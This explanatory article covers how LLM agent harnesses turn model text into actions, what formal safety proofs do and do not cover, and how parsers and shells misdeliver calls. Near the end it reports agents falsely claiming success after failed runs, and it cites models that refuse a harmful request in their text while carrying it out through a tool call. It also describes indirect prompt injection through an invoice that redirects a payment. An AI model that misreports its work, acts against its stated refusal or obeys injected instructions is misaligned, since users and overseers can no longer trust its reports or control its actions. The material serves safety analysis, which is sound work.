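# The text-to-action interface and safety guarantees for LLM agents

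## How a language model's text becomes an action

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent combines an LLM with software that treats some of its output as instructions and carries them out, for example by running a program or sending a message. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code comparison of eleven coding agents, calls this software the harness and defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

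The text-to-action interface is the part of the harness between the model's output and the operation that runs. It matters for safety because formal guarantees about agents usually apply to actions that a rule picks from a known set, but the model produces only text.

The running example is an office assistant that works for an employee of a small firm and has tools for listing files, deleting files, sending email and making payments. Listing files by mistake does little harm. A deleted file may survive in a backup, but nobody can reliably recall an email or a payment.

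### One step of an agent

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to clear out old drafts and tell a colleague which ones are gone. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the tools, the request, and the history of the run so far. The model samples a continuation, which may contain reasoning followed by a request to list the folder "drafts". A parser searches the text for such a request and converts it into a tool call, meaning a tool name with arguments. If the parser finds no valid action, it returns the abstain symbol, ⊥. A dispatcher looks up the tool name and passes the arguments to the executor, the program that carries out the call, which here is the file system. The executor returns a list of file names, the harness adds the list to the history, and the next step starts from a longer prompt. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary reply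 with no tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one such step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model's output includes a call to a tool named "shell", whose arguments are a string containing JSON (a common text format for structured data). One JSON field contains a command that prints a file. Codex runs the command, attaches the output to the call under a shared identifier, and queries the model again with a prompt that begins with the entire previous prompt. Even this harmless read is therefore interpreted in three separate steps. One program unpacks the response, another unpacks the arguments, and the shell interprets the command.

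*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) includes a complete version of the loop in 18 lines of code. Most of what can go wrong is in the parts that the loop calls.

One of those parts is the executor, which may be on the user's machine or elsewhere. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's application runs most tools. Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search and code execution, and they have usually finished by the time the application sees the call, so a check inside the application comes too late to stop them. Protections can also differ between executors. Bolin explains that Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox (a restricted environment), but tools from outside providers must enforce their own limits.

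Early agents used free prose where current agents use tool calls. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes agents tested for the evaluation organisation METR. The model wrote a description of its next action, and a "scaffolding program" parsed and executed it, in many cases after a human overseer had reviewed it. Model developers have since trained their models on fixed call formats. Anthropic now tells developers that if they are writing a text-matching pattern to extract a decision from prose, the decision should have been a tool call.

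### The composed policy

In the theory of sequential decisions, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent has seen to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Nobody writes that rule down for an LLM agent. It results from chaining the prompt builder, the model and the parser, and Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, express the chain in one line:

π(a | h) = Pr[ ψ(y) = a ], with y drawn from q( · | φ(h) )

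The serialiser φ turns the history h, the sequence of past actions and observations, into a prompt. The model and its sampling settings define q, a probability distribution over continuations of the prompt, and y is one continuation drawn from it. The parser ψ maps y either to an action in the set A or to ⊥. So the probability that the agent takes action a after history h is the probability that the model generates a continuation that the parser maps to a.

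Many texts can yield the same action, and the formula adds them up:

π(a | h) = Σ q(y | φ(h)), summed over every y with ψ(y) = a

Each term is itself a product of token probabilities. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) writes this product as the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end of the text.

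Changing the parser ψ can change the policy even when the model and prompt stay the same. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the office assistant's model produces four texts after some history: "ACTION: list_files" with probability 0.70, "ACTION: delete_drafts" with 0.15, "Action: list files" with 0.05, and "I will list the files first." with 0.10. A parser that requires an exact match gives listing 0.70, deletion 0.15 and ⊥ 0.15. A parser that ignores capitals and underscores raises listing to 0.75. One that accepts any sentence about listing files raises it to 0.85 and never returns ⊥.

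The probabilities of real actions add up to one only when ⊥ has probability zero. Otherwise the harness needs a rule for what to do when the parser returns ⊥, and that rule becomes part of the agent's behaviour. If the harness substitutes a default action d, then d occurs with probability π(d | h) + π(⊥ | h), where the second term covers text that the parser could not turn into an action. Chattopadhayay and Halder resample once at temperature zero, the setting at which a model picks its most probable token, and use a default action if the new text is also malformed. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, by Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), the parser also returns an action or ⊥, and the agent does nothing for that turn if it returns ⊥. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), the parser supplies a default action or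 raises an error. Commercial harnesses tend to add the failure to the history instead. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, for example, advises developers to return an error message, after which Claude typically makes two or three corrected attempts.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) draws the line between text and action differently, treating the generated tokens as most of what an action consists of. This is convenient for training because the learning algorithm adjusts the tokens. But it blurs the distinction that matters for safety, since a text that discusses deleting a file and a text that causes the deletion would both be actions. *Darwin Mobile Agent* and the formula above both separate text from action.

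The formula simplifies what happens in practice. The serialiser loses information. Codex, for instance, replaces a long conversation with a shorter list of items once the token count passes a threshold. Two histories that contain the same facts in a different order become different prompts and can lead to different action probabilities. Hosted models can vary from run to run even at temperature zero, as Chattopadhayay and Halder point out, so q is not perfectly fixed. Some models emit several tool calls in one response, in which case a has to stand for the whole batch. The formula also ends at a, so it leaves out the executor.

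### A menu, a structured call and a shell command

How much that omission matters depends on what kind of thing a is. The table shows three ways a developer could let the office assistant delete drafts.

| | Fixed menu | Structured call | Shell command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the model | `ACTION: delete_drafts` | `{"name": "delete_file", "input": {"path": "drafts/march.docx"}}` | `rm drafts/*.docx` |
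| What the parser settles | The menu entry | The tool and the value of each argument | Where the command starts and ends |
| What the executor settles | Nothing beyond running a prepared routine | Which file the path refers to | Which programs run, and on which files |
| Possible actions | One per entry | Every combination of tool and arguments | Every string the shell accepts |

Research on decision-making often gives the model a menu of actions. Dilkes and colleagues train a model on two grid games with the actions up, down, left and right, and Chattopadhayay and Halder accept only a single line that names an action from the list. With four entries, a run of ten steps has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible action sequences, which a computer can enumerate. The developer defines each entry in advance, but this makes the menu rigid. An assistant with only "delete_drafts" cannot delete the other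 drafts and keep the one that the employee still needs.

A structured call adds data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines an action as a type from a finite list, together with values for that type's arguments. The set of actions is infinite whenever the values come from an infinite domain, but even a finite set can be unmanageable. Fifty payees and amounts from one cent to €1,000 make five million possible payments. A 1,000-character email has more than 10^1431 possible bodies, even if it uses only lower-case letters and spaces. No one can review such a set entry by entry, so any rule about it has to refer to the arguments.

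Software can guarantee the form of a structured call. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes grammar-constrained sampling, which limits the model to tokens that keep its output within a schema, the developer's declaration of argument names and types. A booking tool that expects a whole number of passengers will then receive 2 and never "two". Without that restriction, mismatches are easy to produce. In Bolin's example, the tool definition declares the command as an array, but the sample call passes a single string, perhaps only to keep the example short. But a schema constrains types, so a payment of the right type can still go to the wrong supplier, and the path "drafts/march.docx" is a valid string even if a link in the file system makes it lead to a signed contract instead of a draft.

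The executor determines almost all of what a shell command does. The tool in Anthropic's *Bash tool* has one main argument, a string that holds the entire command, and nearly any text satisfies that type. The shell splits the string into words, replaces patterns such as the asterisk with the file names that match at that moment, and starts the programs. It also keeps state from earlier calls, so a command to delete every document in the current folder may remove drafts or contracts, depending on which folder an earlier command switched to. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, instead opens a new shell for each call. A change of folder therefore does not last, and the same sequence of commands can have different results in the two systems.

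The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can do. The agents in *Harness Engineering* range from one with only a shell to one with more than a hundred tools, and the agent with only a shell can take more actions than an agent with a hundred narrow tools. Many products combine structured tool calls with shell commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 typed tools, including a shell, and its instructions tell the model to prefer a dedicated tool where one exists because users can then review the work more easily. In Bolin's example, Codex places a shell command inside a structured call, which makes the call's structure easy to check but leaves the command as unrestricted as before.

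### Traces, effects and injected instructions

A single tool call often can't be judged by itself. Three payments of €200 to the same supplier in one day may each be allowed, but together they break a daily limit of €500. Formal work therefore evaluates the trace, the sequence of actions the agent takes in a run.

The limit is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up in some finite beginning of the trace. In Ray's notation, a policy P is a set of acceptable infinite traces, so it is a rule to enforce rather than a rule for choosing actions. P is a safety property if, for every trace x outside it, there is a number n such that no continuation of the first n actions of x belongs to P. The third €200 payment breaks the limit irreversibly, because nothing the assistant does afterwards can bring the day's total back under it. "Every payment is eventually followed by a receipt"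 is not a safety property, because a missing receipt could always arrive later. Ray's own example, an email and payments assistant, also has a daily cap, along with a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Software can check the cap by addition, but checking for personal information requires interpreting the message, which Ray assumes only a fallible judge can do.

Such properties can refer to what the agent requested or to what then happened. An effect is what an executed action changes or discloses in the world. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) builds its traces from attempted effects, such as network connections, file accesses and started processes. For a structured payment, the request and the effect nearly match, since one call makes one transfer. For a shell command they can differ greatly, since one line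 may delete forty files, or none if the folder is empty. A rule against deleting anything outside "drafts" is easy to state in terms of effects, but stating it in terms of command strings requires predicting what the shell will do.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an agent reads in order to redirect the agent. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2024) distinguishes direct injection, which adds the attacker's instruction to the user's request, from indirect injection, which hides it in the result of a tool call. For example, an invoice that reaches the office assistant might include an instruction to pay a different account. Once the harness has added the invoice to the history, φ writes that instruction into the same string of tokens as the employee's request, and q depends on the whole string. If the attack works, the model outputs a well-formed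 payment call with a real account number and a plausible amount. The parser extracts the call correctly, the schema accepts it, and the bank carries it out.

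## What a safety proof about the policy covers

In the invoice attack, the fault is in the policy, and everything after it works correctly. The fault can also come after the policy, so an agent can delete the wrong file even when its policy has been proved to pick only harmless actions. Concluding that an agent is safe because its policy is safe requires three further premises, and published proofs differ in which of these they establish and which they assume.

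### From a safe policy to a safe agent

Suppose the firm wants a guarantee that the office assistant never destroys a document outside the folder "drafts". A proof needs a model of the world: a set of states, each recording which files exist and where, and a rule that gives the effect of every action in every state. For one step of the agent, starting in state s, the argument has four premises:

- The policy premise: the policy picks an action a that is harmless in s, according to the model.
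- The parser premise: the parser returns a.
- The executor premise: carrying out a in s has the effect that the model assigns to it.
- The state premise: the state is still s when the executor acts.

If all four hold, the effect is harmless and the agent ends up in a state that the model predicted. The same argument then applies to the next step, and so on to the end of the run. If any of them fails, the guarantee can also fail for every later step, because the agent may be in a state that the proof does not cover.

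Any of the premises can fail while the others hold. The policy may pick a contract for deletion. It may pick "drafts/march.docx", but the parser may extract the path of a contract that the model mentioned in its reasoning. The parser may extract the right path, but that path may be a link to a contract. Or a colleague may save the signed contract as "drafts/march.docx" after the assistant lists the folder and before it deletes the file.

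A safety proof usually concerns the policy premise, which is already demanding because somebody has to define "harmless". According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), enforcement guarantees require a formal language with precise semantics and, typically, a well-defined vocabulary of actions, such as system calls. A rule like "do not share sensitive data" meets neither condition, since what counts as sensitive depends on the context. Translating such rules into formal ones introduces errors that the proof cannot reveal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated plain-language tasks into a formal planning language. The syntax was valid in 96.1% of cases, but the meaning was correct in 24.8%. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but even if a translator is usually accurate, a verifier that works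 from a wrong translation gives what the survey calls false assurance.

Whether a safety proof needs the parser premise depends on what the proof is about. If it is about the composed policy π(a | h), which already contains the parser, the action picked is by definition the one the parser returned, and it remains only to check that the deployed agent uses the same parser. If it is about a decision made upstream, such as the intention the model states in prose, the proof needs the premise because the action can differ from that decision. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena, 2026) tested six frontier models and found cases in all six where the model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through a tool call.

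### Model checking with the parser inside

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, puts the parser inside the object of the proof. They model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and available action, the probabilities of the next state. The LLM agent is the function

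π(s) = O( f( I(s) ) )

where the encoder I, the LLM f and the parser O take the places of φ, q and ψ in the composed policy. The agent is memoryless, meaning that each prompt describes only the current state and leaves out how the agent got there.

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy fixes that choice in every state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with known probabilities. The tool builds this induced Markov chain step by step. It starts in the initial state, asks the LLM for an action, adds every state that the action could lead to, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. It then passes the chain to Storm, a decade-old model checker (Volk, Heck and colleagues, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, 2026). Storm numerically computes the probability of an unwanted event, such as a taxi running out of fuel,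 over the whole chain, whereas a simulation would estimate it from samples. A few queries can therefore cover infinitely many possible runs. Confusing prompts, bad answers and parser errors are all reflected in the chain and affect the result.

One of the test environments, Frozen Lake, is a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes. The agent chooses up, down, left or right, but moves in that direction with probability one third and otherwise slips to one side. For four of the five LLMs, the probability of eventually falling into a hole was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The LLMs were small open models running on a single machine, so these scores don't indicate how current systems would perform.

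The fifth model, Mistral 7B, had a probability of zero, but its agent never reaches the goal. Its chain contains four states, and even the shortest route to the goal passes through seven. The four states and ten transitions match a policy that always answers "up". Under that policy, the agent starts in the top row, bumps into the edge and slides back and forth along a row without holes. The proof is correct, but the property it proves is too weak to be of much use. The tool's property language, probabilistic computation tree logic, can express a better one, that the agent reaches the goal without falling into a hole, and the always-up policy would satisfy it with probability zero.

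The calculation also relies on fixed random seeds. An LLM normally samples its answers, so it could act differently on two visits to the same state. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb fix the seeds so that the same prompt always produces the same answer, partly because the software that ran their models did not expose the token probabilities. The proof therefore covers only one draw per state. The earlier hypothetical assistant deletes the drafts with probability 0.15 when its answers are sampled. If the fixed seed happens to produce a listing instead, the induced chain contains no deletion and the computed risk is zero. A proof for the sampled agent would need a chain that includes every possible action, weighted by its probability.

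### Defaults that are real moves

When the parser O finds no valid action and returns a default, that default is part of the verified function. This is the right way to handle it, but it doesn't make the default safe. Frozen Lake has no "do nothing" action, so any default is a move on slippery ice. If the cells are numbered from 0 to 15, row by row, the holes are at 5, 7, 11 and 12. In cell 4, at the left edge, "left" is harmless because the agent either stays put or slips to cell 0 or 8. In cell 6, between two holes, no default is safe. "Left" and "right" each have a one-third chance of ending in a hole, and "up" and "down" each have a two-thirds chance, because slipping to either side is fatal.

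The other environments have similar problems. In the stock-trading task, the prompt states that an illegal choice counts as "hold", but prices move while the agent holds. In the taxi task, the agent uses up fuel. The only faulty answers in the runs that finished also came from the taxi task, where DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave two in a chain of just six states. The computed probability of running out of fuel was zero, which may be partly because of the default.

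In a follow-up study, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), an LLM writes all the weights of a small neural network, which then acts as the policy. The network outputs one number per action and the agent takes the action with the largest number, so the running agent has no text to parse. Malformed text can occur only during construction, where it just requires another call to the LLM. Of 95 answers, 40 described a network of the wrong shape, and a validation step rejected them. With the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, all 18 runs of the main experiment produced a network that achieves the best possible probability, which on Frozen Lake is a 0.822 chance of reaching the goal. The result is also reproducible, because the network stays the same once the LLM has written it. The tool still applies one default. If the network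 picks an unavailable action, the tool substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order.

Gross also shows how narrow an exact proof can be. Six of the networks steer a taxi and complete two jobs with probability one. When Gross raised the number of jobs to three and changed nothing else, four networks still succeeded every time, but the other two had probability zero of completing the third job. The original proofs were correct but did not cover the states after the second job. In another run, a repair step raised a network's share of optimal decisions from 37.9% to 98.4%, but only the model checker revealed that the probability of meeting a fuel-safety requirement had fallen from one to zero.

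In these games, the executor premise and the state premise hold by definition. Each move has exactly the effect that the model assigns to it, because the model defines the game, and nobody else can change the board while the LLM is thinking. A model for the office assistant would have to specify how the file system treats links, what the email server does with a bounced message, and what colleagues might do while the LLM is thinking. The method is also slow on much smaller problems. DeepSeek-R1 needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

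### A proof about a belief state

The Belief-State Engine, by Chattopadhayay and Halder, addresses agents that cannot see the state directly. Its standard example is the Tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. It earns 10 points for opening the treasure's door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's.

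A sensible player keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it with Bayes' rule after every sound. A player who has heard the tiger once on the left believes with probability 0.85 that it is there. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second sound from the left raises the belief to about 0.97 and the expected reward to about +6.7, so the player should listen again before opening a door.

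The engine does this arithmetic outside the LLM. At each step, the LLM sees a fixed description of the task and the current belief, but no record of past actions and observations. Theorem 9 then states that the agent is a Markov policy on beliefs: the probabilities of its next action depend on the current belief and on nothing else in the history. In symbols, with b for the belief, o for an observation and U for the Bayes update,

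Pr( b′, a′ | b, a ) = Σ 1[ b′ = U(b, a, o) ] · Pr( o | b, a ) · π( a′ | b′ ), summed over every o

where 1[ … ] equals one if the condition in the brackets is true and zero otherwise. The proof goes through the factors in turn. The chance of each observation depends on the history only through the current belief and action. The old belief, the action and the observation together determine the new belief. The LLM then draws its next action from a distribution that depends only on the new belief. So the next pair of belief and action depends only on the present pair, which is the Markov property.

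This result is about structure, and it establishes the policy premise only when combined with a separate proof that the actions are good. An LLM that opened the left door every time would satisfy Theorem 9. Chattopadhayay and Halder claim more in the paper's abstract, where they say that the agent inherits optimality guarantees, but they later state that the theorem "does not assert" that the LLM's policy is optimal. The theorem also assumes a correct model of how states change and how observations arise. If that model is wrong, the belief is wrong too. The theorem no longer applies if the LLM sees the raw history, as it does in most deployed harnesses.

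Malformed output complicates the picture, because the harness then makes its one retry at temperature zero and, if that fails too, falls back on the default d, which in the Tiger problem is to listen. Let π be the policy at the normal temperature and π₀ the policy at temperature zero. The agent that actually runs follows a third policy:

π′(a | b) = π(a | b) + π(⊥ | b) · ( π₀(a | b) + π₀(⊥ | b) · 1[a = d] )

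Every term on the right depends only on b, so π′ is still a Markov policy on beliefs and Theorem 9 still applies, but to π′. Suppose that at a belief of 0.85 the LLM opens a door with probability 0.50, listens with probability 0.40 and produces malformed text with probability 0.10. If the retry always opens a door, the agent opens one 60% of the time. If the retry always fails, the agent listens 50% of the time. The theorem covers both agents, although they earn different rewards and run different risks.

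The retry and the default preserve the Markov property because neither depends on anything earlier in the run. A harness that allowed only three retries in a whole run, or kept the error message in the prompt for later steps, would lose the property because later steps would depend on earlier errors. Unlike Frozen Lake, the Tiger problem has a convenient default action, which is to listen. Listening loses one point, leaves the tiger where it is and provides more evidence, so a malformed answer makes the agent more cautious.

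In the experiment with GPT-4o, the agent with the engine chose the right door in 38 of 40 episodes (95%). An agent that saw only the latest sound and one that kept track of its belief in prose each chose correctly in 32 of 40. Both opened a door on the first turn every time, while the agent with the engine listened 1.45 times on average. A separate run of the engine with the same prompt and temperature succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes (84%), which the researchers attribute to variation between calls to the model. With samples this small, chance could also account for much of the gap between the two runs.

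The evidence is thinner than the abstract suggests. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of the six comparison methods they had planned, and 40 episodes per environment with one sampling seed each instead of 300 with three. They did not run seven of the ten planned ablations (tests that remove or change one component) or the replication on an open model. One of the missing ablations would have tested the theorem's central condition by showing the LLM its raw history. The abstract mentions all ten ablations and the replication as if they had been run, but the body of the paper says the budget did not allow the missing experiments.

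A second environment, a simulated network attack, produced no clear difference in reward. Its code also differs from its description. In the description, a patch usually makes a machine secure, but in the code no action changes the underlying state. The researchers disclose this. It is a small example of the executor premise failing, because the effect of an action differed from the one in the written model.

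### Proofs about rules, workflows and plans

Other recent proofs concern something other than an LLM's policy. *Tether* (2026) is a monitoring system that checks an agent's actions against written rules. Its proof, in the proof-checking language Lean, shows that the rules preserve certain properties, such as keeping secret data out of the agent's context, over abstract traces of any length. An LLM writes the proof and Lean checks it, so an error by the LLM cannot produce a false theorem. But the theorem is about abstract actions, and it does not establish that an event on a real computer corresponds to the right abstract action.

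*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies workflows, which are structured descriptions of the steps an agent should take. Each step has preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps provide what later ones need. The proof rests on an explicit assumption, called LLMExec, that the LLM can produce a result satisfying a step's postconditions if the step's preconditions hold. This only requires that success be possible, so a step that succeeds one time in ten meets it. A further layer therefore checks whether the assumption held in actual runs, partly by using an LLM as judge. Verification does not show that any particular run will go well, but it is useful for finding badly designed workflows. Workflows that passed verification outperformed those that failed by an average of 11.94%.

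*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) verifies a structured plan before the agent calls any tool, then uses the plan to guide and restrict the agent while it works. The paper reports no violations of the specified rules and 1.7 times the task success of the best alternatives. Because no tool has run when the plan is verified, the plan can only be checked against a description of what the tools will do. The state premise is also more likely to fail here than in a step-by-step check. If the assistant verifies a ten-step plan at nine o'clock and reaches the last step at ten, the folder may have changed in between.

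| Work | What the proof establishes | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* | The risk of a bad outcome for prompt, LLM and parser together, at fixed seeds | The game's rules, and a state that only the agent changes |
| Gross | The same for a small network that produces no text | The same |
| Chattopadhayay and Halder | Actions depend on the history only through the belief | A correct model of states and observations; the quality of the LLM's choices |
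| *Tether* | Written rules preserve their properties over all abstract traces | Abstract actions match real events |
| Wang and colleagues | The steps of a workflow fit together | Each step can achieve its postconditions |
| He and colleagues | A plan obeys the specifications before it starts | Tools behave as described |

### Small errors over a long run

Where a premise holds most of the time but not always, probabilities can take the place of certainties. Suppose that with a perfect interface the policy would cause a violation somewhere in a run with probability at most p. Suppose also that at each step the interface misdelivers with probability at most ε, where misdelivery means that the parser, executor or state premise fails. As long as no misdelivery has occurred, the real run is identical to the run with a perfect interface. A run of H steps can therefore go wrong only if the policy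 itself fails or if at least one of the H steps misdelivers. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

Pr( the run fails ) ≤ p + Hε

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.01, ε = 0.001 and H = 200. The bound is then 0.21, of which the interface contributes 0.2. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one misdelivery is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Proving a smaller p would hardly lower the bound. To reduce the interface's share to 0.01, ε would have to be one in 20,000. A developer would need about 60,000 independent test steps without a misdelivery to show that with 95% confidence.

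The bound does not require misdeliveries to be independent, and they tend to cluster. If one run in a thousand used a folder whose name confused the parser at every step, ε would still average 0.001, but only 0.1% of runs would be affected. The bound is also pessimistic because many misdeliveries are harmless, such as a second listing of the same folder. For a run of 1,000 steps at the same ε, the bound reaches one and gives no information.

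*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to layers of protection instead of steps. One layer checks whether a plan matches the user's intent and the applicable rules, another checks whether the system is certified for its current environment, and the third checks whether physical execution stays within safe limits. If the layers work with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, all three work with probability at least p_U + p_O + p_F − 2, which is 0.97 when each probability is 0.99.

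They also give a second, supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the probabilities that two layers fail together, but it is wrong whenever all three layers can fail at once. Suppose one kind of prompt defeats every layer, makes up 10% of the inputs, and is the only cause of failure. Each layer then works with probability 0.9, and so does the whole system, but the formula gives 2.7 − 2 + 0.3 = 1, which would mean the system never fails.

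These probabilities are also difficult to estimate. Bensalem and colleagues explain that each step of an agent depends on the context created by earlier steps, so 200 steps from one run provide less information than 200 independent samples. If the developer switches to a new model, the old estimates no longer apply.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

A measured ε is an average over the inputs that happened to occur in testing:

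ε = Σ P(x) · e(x), summed over every input x

Here P(x) is how often input x occurs, and e(x) is the probability of a misdelivery when it does. Parsers and shells are mostly deterministic programs, which process the same text in the same state the same way each time. So an ε of 0.001 usually means that about one input in a thousand has some feature that the software always mishandles, rather than that the software fails at random once in a thousand steps.

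An honest user meets such an input rarely and by accident, but an attacker looks for one and then sends it every time, which replaces P with a distribution the attacker chooses. The relevant probability is then the largest e(x) among the inputs the attacker can bring about. If an outsider can name an email attachment, and one file name in a million makes the office assistant delete the wrong document, that probability is close to one. Further tests on ordinary file names make the estimate of the average more precise but don't measure the risk from that name.

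Attackers usually influence the agent's text only indirectly, because the LLM reads the invoice and may not copy the dangerous string into the text the parser receives. This reduces e(x), but an attacker can send more invoices. If each invoice independently has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 99.4%.

The policy's failure probability p has the same weakness. A value of p measured on ordinary tasks is not an upper bound for tasks that contain injected instructions. A developer also cannot assume that the failures measured by p and ε are independent, because a single malicious document can both redirect the model and contain the string that the parser misreads. Bensalem and colleagues raise a similar concern that an adversarial prompt may defeat all protective layers at once if they share one LLM. There is little evidence on how well verified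 agents withstand such attacks. Dantas and colleagues found that adversarial testing of the whole chain, from specification to enforcement, was systematically absent from the literature they reviewed.

To hold against an adversary, a guarantee about the interface must cover every input the adversary can produce. This is feasible for a small, exact interface. If a parser accepts four strings and returns ⊥ for everything else, there are only four cases to check, whatever an attacker sends. A parser that tolerates variations in wording, or an executor that accepts any shell command, has no such limit on the number of cases.

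## Output that fails to parse or has more than one reading

An interface can fail on an ordinary request, even when nobody is trying to break it. The table shows four ways this can happen in the office assistant.

| Failure | What the model writes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No action found | A sensible request to list "drafts", in a format the parser does not recognise | The harness takes it for an ordinary reply and ends the run |
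| Several candidate actions | "I could call delete_file, but list_files is safer" | The parser picks one of the two names |
| A valid action that is not the one meant | `rm -r drafts old`, to delete a folder called "drafts old" | The shell deletes two other folders, "drafts" and "old" |
| Text and tool call disagree | "I will leave the contract alone", followed by a call that deletes it | The contract is gone |

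In the third row, the model left out the quotation marks around a name that contains a space. The shell splits the line at each space, so `rm` receives two arguments instead of one, and the folder the employee wanted to remove is not deleted.

### No action found

When the parser returns ⊥, either the model did not request an action or it requested one that the parser missed. Wang and Sang explain in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) that the harness may receive the same output in both cases, a successful response with an empty list of tool calls.

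They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, on the benchmark that Patil, Mao and colleagues introduced in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025). With the prompt template and parser recommended for the model's family, it scored 0.00 on the simplest category. With a template and parser made for this particular model, the same weights scored 0.96. The template, which is part of the serialiser φ, has to match the parser ψ. Replacing only one of them produced no parsed calls in 200 requests, while replacing both produced 196. Neither component had a bug, but the original template led the model to write calls in a different format from the one the parser expected.

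A more capable model can make this problem worse. Under the mismatched setup, the server reported no calls for any of the five model sizes, but an automatic count found unparsed calls in 80 of 100 responses from the largest model and in none of 100 from the smallest.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a similar case with Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The same model on vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, produced 218. Two of the three causes were in the serialiser. It left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, and it turned empty messages into a printed data structure. The third was in the parser, which expected call identifiers such as "functions.search:2" and discarded the whole call if the model wrote "search:2". Fixes to the template raised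 the number of valid calls to 1,007.

Missed calls also affect training. Wang and Sang trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice with reinforcement learning, changing only the parser. The agent executed 10 tool calls with the original parser and 16,844 with the repaired one. The model trained with the repaired parser did not solve more held-out problems, although one run of 150 steps is a weak test.

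### Several candidate actions

A model often mentions actions without requesting them. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that in 352 of 500 responses, the model reached its 200-token limit while still reasoning. A permissive parser searched the unfinished reasoning for tool names and returned one. With the same parser, an office assistant cut off after "I must not use delete_file until the employee confirms" would have requested a deletion. The researchers later changed the parsing rule so that unfinished reasoning counts as no call.

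The text may also contain several calls that are all meant to run. In Wang and Sang's repaired training run, the harness ran only the first call in each response and silently dropped 68 calls from 40 responses. Suppose the office assistant writes one call that pays an invoice and another that marks it as paid. If the harness drops the second call, the invoice still looks unpaid, and somebody may pay it again.

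Models also write the wrong number of calls. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, reports that this was more common in models' dedicated function-calling mode than with ordinary prompts. In one BFCL category, the average was about 77.5 errors in function-calling mode and 21 with ordinary prompts. A format designed for tool calls therefore does not necessarily reduce every kind of error.

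### A valid action that is not the one meant

The assistant can delete the wrong folders even if the model correctly quotes the folder name. If the model writes `rm -r "drafts old"` and another program strips the quotes before the command runs, `rm` tries to delete two folders, `drafts` and `old`, instead of the one named `drafts old`.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often software alters a correct call in this way. A command may pass through five stages between the harness and the program that runs it, and each stage may parse it again. They replaced the real program with a harmless recorder and replayed logged commands. Because different strings can express the same command, they used the receiving program's parser to decide whether the meaning had changed.

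The main data are 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions on Windows computers at one company. The software altered 1,199 of them, which is 2.5% of all calls and 10.0% of the calls with features that put them at risk, such as backslashes or long text. If every alteration counts as a misdelivery, ε is 0.025 and the earlier bound p + Hε reaches one after 40 steps. When Claude Code's shell tool on Windows merged pairs of backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 535 of 663 cases.

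On Linux, harnesses can avoid this problem by passing the whole command to the shell as one argument. Those that did so altered none of more than 165,000 calls.

In one of the researchers' controlled tests, a Windows setup that parses commands twice altered 737 of 1,165 calls. Spaces caused most of these changes, with 662 of the calls altered at a value that contained a space. The tools in that test usually rejected the altered calls because of the extra argument. But `rm` accepts any number of names, so it would carry out the altered command.

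### Text that disagrees with the tool call

The employee mostly sees what the assistant writes, which may not match what it did. In tests designed to trigger altered commands, Yang and colleagues found that agents reported success in 665 of 949 failed runs. In one task, 13 models had to save a change to a code repository with a message containing quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but only one of 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 the model falsely reported success.

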